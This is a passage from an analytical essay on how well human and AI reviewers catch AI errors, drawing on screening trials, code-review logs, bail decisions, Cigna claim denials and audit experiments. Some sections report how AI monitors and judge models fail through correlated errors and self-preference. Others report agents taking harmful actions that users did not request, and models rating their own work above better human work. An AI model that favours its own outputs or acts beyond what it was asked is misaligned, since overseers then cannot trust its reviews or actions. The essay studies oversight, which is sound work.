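| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The first row comes from an earlier analysis that *Augmentation or erosion* summarises. In an interim analysis, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI support and 2.0% without it.

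The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers and colleagues wanted to show that AI support would not raise this rate by 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely, but it doesn't establish a decrease.

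The rise in the share of cancers caught is statistically significant, but this share can rise without any fall in interval cancers. It is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised the share from about 74% to 78%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have done any harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so nobody knows how many of each there were.

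### A larger but weaker study in Germany

PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites, covered more than 460,000 women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes the software used. It labelled 59% of the examinations in the AI group "normal", and radiologists could see this label before they started reading. It also had a safety net: if a radiologist cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert and marked the suspicious area so that the radiologist could reconsider.

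With AI support, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3. The safety net shows the machine's answer only after the radiologist has committed to one, which is the feature that looked most promising against automation bias. It showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, leading to 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the estimated gain, but a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

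Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, which badly distorted the comparison. Some used it for the examinations labelled normal and then switched to their usual program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without the software. Before the correction, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the other group had 38.4. The correction turned this increase into a slight decrease, so the result on recalls depends heavily on it. A placebo test, in which AI could have made no difference, found an effect of only 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the margin of error was more than ten percentage points either way.

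Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software. More than half of the estimated gain in detection was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never spread. The increase in invasive cancers detected, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000 women, could be due to chance. PRAIM shows that such a system can work across many sites and radiologists, but MASAI is much better evidence that AI support increases detection.

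### Who should read what

A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to comparing all the options, because two radiologists and an AI system read the same 55,581 examinations. The researchers could then work out what each combination would have found. Sossavi and colleagues give these figures:

| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalls per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 29.3 |
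| One radiologist and AI | 4.70 | 28.0 |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 15.5 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 4.84 | 31 |

AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. One radiologist working with the AI found 0.27 more cancers and recalled 12.5 more women per 1,000 than the AI alone, or about 46 recalls for each additional cancer. Two radiologists without AI recalled six or seven women for each cancer they found. Finding a cancer may still be worth 46 recalls, but the same ratio would be a bad trade for catching a cheap error on an insurance claim.

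AI's accuracy in reading mammograms may vary between settings. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone and measured how often it would rank a mammogram with cancer above one without. The average was 89%, but they estimate that the figure could be between 73% and 96% in a new setting. They therefore recommend testing a system locally before using it, and support AI for triage or as a second reader but not as a replacement for radiologists.

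The results also depend on how the AI and the radiologists divide the work. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, most of them simulations on past examinations. When AI decided which examinations needed more or fewer readers, detection stayed about the same, recalls fell by 11%, and the number of initial readings fell by 44% to 70%. When AI replaced the second radiologist, detection again stayed about the same, but recalls varied a lot between studies. This arrangement can save less labour than it seems, because another radiologist may have to settle each disagreement between the first radiologist and the AI.

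Recalling every woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flags avoids that extra work. In one German simulation, this rule found as many cancers as double reading, but it raised recalls from 13% to as much as 25%. The rule corresponds to the arrangement in Sah and Stiglitz's model where both reviewers must approve, which also nearly doubled false alarms.

PRAIM gives a rough idea of how much people add by reading cases that AI has labelled normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with that label in the AI group, or one in about 7,700. If handlers found errors at that rate in the files a screening model had passed, each error found would cost about $15,500 at $2 a review. But the radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on these examinations and may have trusted the label too much, so they may have missed other cancers. Eisemann and colleagues estimated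 that if nobody read these examinations, detection would still be 17% higher than without AI and recalls would be 15% lower.

### When a person makes the AI worse

AI often helps a person who would otherwise work alone. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which software that pointed out growths in real time raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous one from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra growths were small, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer. But the review also describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 hardly changed doctors' scores on difficult diagnoses (76% with it and 74% without). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access failed to use better answers that were available to them.

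The largest summary of such experiments is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. The results depended heavily on the circumstances:

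| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |

Another group's experiments illustrate the last two rows. They used the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone correctly recognised 55% of fake hotel reviews. With the AI they reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. When classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found a similar pattern in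 earlier experiments on matching faces. People with AI advice did not do better than the AI alone in any of those experiments.

These results weigh against the kind of human review insurers would probably use. Checking a claim is a choice between fixed options, and the AI is right 98% of the time, probably more often than a hurried handler. The experiments suggest that a handler who makes the final decision in these conditions would add errors. As AI improves, there will be more tasks where adding a person makes the results worse than the AI's alone. Still, a reviewer who adds some small errors but prevents a few severe ones could be worth having.

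The breast screening trials don't contradict this finding. MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, not with AI alone, and used the AI to decide how many people should read each image. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

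The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same studies and found that participants typically did 30 tasks without practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each task. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though that estimate is uncertain.

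None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so something else about the studies that gave feedback could explain the difference. The difference is still a good reason to test feedback before giving up on human review. An insurer that plants faulty files to measure its handlers' miss rate can tell them afterwards which ones they missed, at almost no extra cost.

### Choosing the cases for human review

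When people review only some of an AI's outputs, the selection is often based on the AI's own confidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a modest target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of oversight, depending on how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

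How an organisation sets up a model can matter even more. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. Accuracy ranged only from 68% to 70%. But a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41% under another. For the insurer, that would mean reviewing 900 files or 41,000. Part of the variation arose because, in some set-ups, Yorke's method took the score from a point before the model had reached its final answer. An organisation could easily make the same mistake without noticing, and its written policy would be the same either way.

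### Early experiments with critics and debate

AI systems were not yet good at checking each other when *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two of them argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, who might then be able to settle questions too hard to answer unaided. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for a simple baseline without one.

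In the same year, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer that didn't exist.

These results were encouraging, but the models tested are long out of date. The experiments also mainly measured whether AI could help a person judge. Companies now often have one model check another, and nobody reads most of the results. This works only if the second model detects the first one's mistakes.

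### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On another set, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

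Even independent reviewers would choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a tempting wrong answer harms the insurer just as much whatever makes it tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

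A larger panel helps surprisingly little. If each pair of n reviewers has a correlation of r between their errors, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes the panel worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 50 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

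*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) is the most direct study of AI review. It tested pairs of models, drawn from 15 with public weights, on the same true and false claims. In the worst comparisons, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The insurer would see a much lower share, because only 2% of its decisions are faulty. On average, both models accepted 13% of the false claims, and this figure is a better guide for the insurer.

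People often recommend using a checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. The rate was 8.9% for models from different companies and 9.8% for models from the same company, and with another method it was slightly higher for models from different companies. These figures come from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

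The formula for correlated errors shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose two of the insurer's models each miss 20% of faulty decisions, or 400 of the 2,000 errors. Both miss 195 at a correlation of 0.36 and 163 at 0.26, so in either case the second model catches more than half of the errors the first one misses. If the insurer instead kept two models from the same family but found ones that each missed 15%, both would miss only 137. The insurer should therefore choose its checker mainly for accuracy.

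Gorbett and colleagues also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and two models that both do this share an error. The insurer could ask its models whether a policy covers a knee operation and, separately, whether it excludes one.

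This method misses models that are consistently wrong, which are the more dangerous ones. If both models misread the clause on joint surgery, their answers will consistently be that the policy excludes the operation and does not cover it. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find such cases. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar data but only about 65% of the time on new data, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

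In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups of GPT-4o agreed on the topic of 908 questions, but they disagreed with the human coders on 191 of these. Discarding the questions on which the set-ups differed raised measured accuracy from 70% to 79% without correcting any answers. Agreement between models is therefore a weak reason to skip human review, although disagreement is a good reason to ask for it.

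### Judges that favour their own answers

A model grading another model will mark a wrong answer correct if it would give the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, since a judge can't identify the right answer to a question it gets wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On a version of the same test with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. They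 also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

Newer models haven't solved the problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An insurer that asks its claims model to review the model's own refusals should therefore expect it to uphold too many.

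People and AI reviewers may also not keep up with the systems they check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Where proof can replace judgement

For some questions about software, nobody has to trust a reviewer. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program in mathematical language and then writes a proof that the program has it. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, so it doesn't matter whether whoever wrote it was careless, biased or trying to deceive.

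Formal verification used to take too much work for almost all software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases, Claude found and fixed bugs first.

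If the proof checker works, a valid proof guarantees that no violation of the property it covers has been missed. But failing to find a proof doesn't show that the program is faulty, and people still have to decide whether the property is the right one. One of the proofs, for a library for RISC-V computer chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and it doesn't show that the programs give correct answers.

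Suppose the insurer wrote its policies as formal rules and proved that its payment software never refuses a claim that the rules cover. If the rules left out knee operations, the software would refuse every claim for one, and the proof would still be valid. So people would have to compare the rules with the policy wording. That is a better use of their time than reading 100,000 decisions, since they only need to do it once per policy and can spend days on it.

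The proof also wouldn't show that the AI had read the medical file correctly. A doctor's letter might describe the operation ambiguously or mention an earlier injury that affects whether the policy applies. No formal statement defines the correct reading of such a letter, so the insurer would still need a fallible reviewer to check the AI's reading.

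## What the records of deployed review show

In most of the experiments and trials above, researchers knew the right answers or could wait for them. People who review AI decisions for a living usually have no right answers to check against. Company logs and court files show how many cases reviewers handled, how often they approved, and sometimes how long they took. Finding out which decisions were wrong requires a separate investigation, and in many workplaces nobody has a reason to do one.

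### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually good records of review. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reads the change before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the developers to use AI to double their output within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

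Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Early in the period | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person left a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

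The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A log can't show whether someone who approved without comment had read the code. Careful review became slower. The slowest tenth of changes that received written comments used to take at least 63 hours from first draft to completion. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026.

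Despite all this, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The evidence doesn't show that the lost human review was worthless, because developers revert a change only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. When fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults, and a security hole that no attacker has found yet won't lead to a revert.

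The number of faulty changes can also grow while their share of all changes stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were repairing old code or faults that AI had just introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the test didn't link fixes to the changes that made them necessary.

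The decline in human review may be smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 paper on public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

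### Approving what coding agents do

Coding agents also run commands on a developer's computer, and a wrong command can delete files or publish private data. Many agents therefore ask for permission first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission requests.

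Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. To measure how careful people were, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

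Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers had refused only six of those, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were less likely to refuse the commands the check missed than the ones it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic published these figures while announcing that the automated check would become the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, so readers can't compare its catch rate with its false-alarm rate. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

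Data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users who chose different modes may have been doing different work, and another AI model judged the harm.

### Doctors who signed denials at Cigna

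Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna did this for some tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. A program called PXDX compared each procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed in batches without opening the patients' files.

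Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Cigna told the reporters that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The Associated Press (2023) reported that a class action filed in July 2023 made allegations similar to those in the article.

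These figures show that an insurer can have a qualified person approve every decision and still get almost no review. We can learn very little from them about how well doctors can catch a program's errors because, according to the former employees, the doctors had nothing to compare its answer with.

Appeals leave the share of wrong denials uncertain, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would be 15,000 of the 300,000. ProPublica doesn't give an overall success rate, so suppose that 6,000 of those appeals succeeded. Then at least 2% of the denials were wrong, and the figure would be 97% if every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow this range, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and many others will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than appeal.

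Appeals can go wrong too. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

Before PXDX, Cigna had paid many small claims unread, because denying one in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 it estimated that adding a test of the nervous system to the PXDX list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A careful review of each claim could have cost more than that. The realistic baseline for PXDX was therefore paying every such claim, which would have wasted some money on unnecessary tests, rather than having a doctor read each file. Doctors signed the PXDX denials, which made the process look much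 more careful than it was.

### Judges who override risk scores

Bail judges are far more willing to disagree with an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes.

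An ideal test of whether the overrides helped would compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, it would compare how many offended or missed court with how many would have done so if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. But the judge detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Under the most and least favourable assumptions about them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm would range from 0% to 98%.

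Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's rota. Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so judges on similar shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show roughly how often that whole group would get into trouble. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the rate for a judge who released everyone in the group, and repeated this for different scores.

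An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. For every 1,000 defendants released, about 24 more missed court or were arrested under the judges' choices than would have under the algorithm's. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding the algorithm at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had about as much experience as the other judges but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also reported paying more attention to things the algorithm left out, such as mental health and drug use. The weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

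The result depends on the assumption that judges care only about misconduct before trial, as the law in that city requires. Overrides in sentencing would be harder to judge, because judges there may also consider punishment and deterrence. The algorithms themselves are also not very accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools, which found that when one defendant would get into trouble and another wouldn't, the tools gave the first a higher score in only 64% to 73% of pairs, depending on the study.

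Overrides can also be unfair. Research cited in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that Kentucky judges ignored a tool's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was supposed to increase releases, but it didn't, and racial disparities grew. Green cites evidence from several places that judges often override recommendations to release people.

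Fear of blame may be part of the reason. The economist Alex Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges face less blame for a mistake when the algorithm recommended the decision. A claims handler may likewise find it safer to agree with the machine than to overrule it and risk taking the blame alone.

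Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that, overall, such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help. An organisation that wants to keep human discretion would benefit from identifying its equivalent of the best 10% of judges, but Angelova and colleagues warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show which judges those are.

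### Invented citations in a court filing

On 9 April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. Nine days later, the firm admitted in a letter to the judge that the motion contained AI "hallucinations", meaning false statements and invented sources that a language model presents as real (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). A list attached to the letter corrects 21 passages of the motion, though the firm says people made some of the errors. The list also corrects smaller mistakes in other documents, which the firm does not believe AI caused.

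The firm already had the safeguards a regulator might ask for. Before using AI, lawyers had to complete two training modules that taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and all filings had to go through a separate citation check. The lawyers who prepared the motion didn't follow the AI policy, and the citation check missed the errors.

The firm learned of the errors about a week after filing, when the opposing law firm pointed them out. Opposing lawyers are paid to look for weaknesses, and anyone can look up a citation. The insurer's patients have nobody paid to check their refusal letters, and they can't see most of what the decisions were based on.

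Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, reports that a database of similar incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Lawyers and people representing themselves may have used AI more, and courts and opponents may have become better at spotting invented cases, so the growth doesn't show that the error rate rose fifteenfold. We can't calculate a miss rate from the database without knowing how many filings involved AI and how many of those someone checked.

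### Robodebt: what happened without the checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes human checks. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. From 2015, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the government often assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year.

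But benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. Someone might earn A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claim benefits while out of work for the other half. Averaging turns this into A$650 in every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

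The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed its method, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions of that kind. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme started, and began refunds in July 2020.

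Putting a person back into the process would not have been enough. A clerk who checked the arithmetic would have approved these debts, because the arithmetic was correct. The clerk would have needed payslips, which the program didn't have, and permission to drop the debt. Robodebt is also an extreme case that we know about because it went so badly. Automated payment systems that work don't get a Royal Commission, so we can't use this case to estimate how often removing human checks does harm.

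### What a high approval rate can mean

Nearly all of these records leave out errors that nobody found. They also rarely allow a fair comparison between reviewers, because people choose their tools and managers may send the hardest cases to the best staff. Angelova and colleagues could compare judges only because the court assigned cases almost at random. An insurer could do the same by assigning files to handlers at random.

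The approval rate has its own problem. Let b be the base rate and, as in signal detection theory, let H and F be the shares of faulty and sound outputs that reviewers stop. The share of all outputs that they stop is then

R = b·H + (1 − b)·F.

A log gives R, and a single number can't determine the other three. Suppose three teams of handlers each review 100,000 of the insurer's decisions and approve 97% of them:

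| Team | Faulty decisions | Share of them stopped | Faulty decisions stopped | Sound decisions stopped | Faulty decisions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good AI system | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Careless, with a bad AI system | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Stops files at random | 2,000 | 3% | 60 | 2,940 | 1,940 |

Rechecking every stopped file would expose the random team, because only 2% of its stops would prove justified. But the careless team would look slightly better than the careful one, with 2,000 confirmed errors instead of 1,800.

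### Planting known faults

The insurer can tell the careful and careless teams apart with the planted files described earlier. Out of 200 planted files, the careful team should stop about 180 and the careless team about 40. Anthropic's experiment used the same method, with one planted command per tester. If a handler approves a planted file, the insurer would need to remove it before a letter goes out.

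Planted files also help to estimate how many real errors there are. The estimate is the number of real errors a team caught divided by the share of planted errors it caught. This gives 1,800 ÷ 0.9 = 2,000 for the careful team and 2,000 ÷ 0.2 = 10,000 for the careless team. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by releasing marked fish into a lake and seeing what share of them they catch again.

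The estimate is less precise when reviewers catch few of the planted files. With 200 planted files, the careless team's figure could fall anywhere from about 7,800 to 13,800 by chance alone. Even that range is enough to show that the insurer has a serious problem and that its AI system is as much to blame as its handlers.

A software fault created a similar test at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Staff there used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time the program miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike Cigna's doctors, these workers had other information about each case in front of them. Their record is some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in ordinary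 work.

Planted faults measure only how well reviewers catch faults of the same kind. If the insurer plants files with the wrong patient's name, it won't learn whether reviewers catch misreadings of the clause on joint surgery. It can copy errors that appeals revealed, but those may be easier to notice than others. It also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has discovered.

To find those, the insurer could draw 1,000 approved files at random and have an expert decide each one without seeing the earlier answer. If the expert is always right, this should turn up about two errors for the careful team and 82 for the careless one. The review would cost $20,000, at $20 a file. The insurer could then plant copies of any new errors the expert found.

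## Audits: a field experiment, inspection records and the first audits of AI

The expert who rechecks 1,000 approved files for the insurer has no reason to hide errors, because the insurer is paying to learn about them. An auditor who reports to a regulator may have a reason, because the insurer then wants a favorable report and can hire somebody else next year if it doesn't get one. In most industries it is hard to tell how much this distorts the results, because nobody repeats the auditor's work. Four economists arranged for such repeat checks in the Indian state of Gujarat.

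### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a certified audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The system was strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could take on at most 15 factories a year. A firm had to give up a client after three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had never taken.

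Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They left 240 under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
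- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old rules, where the auditors had no warning that anyone might check.

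### How many violations the auditors hid

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The repeated measurements put 59% of the factories over it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that band, though they would have shown the same cluster if factories had been carefully keeping their emissions just below the limit.

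Across all pollutants, the results were roughly as follows:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
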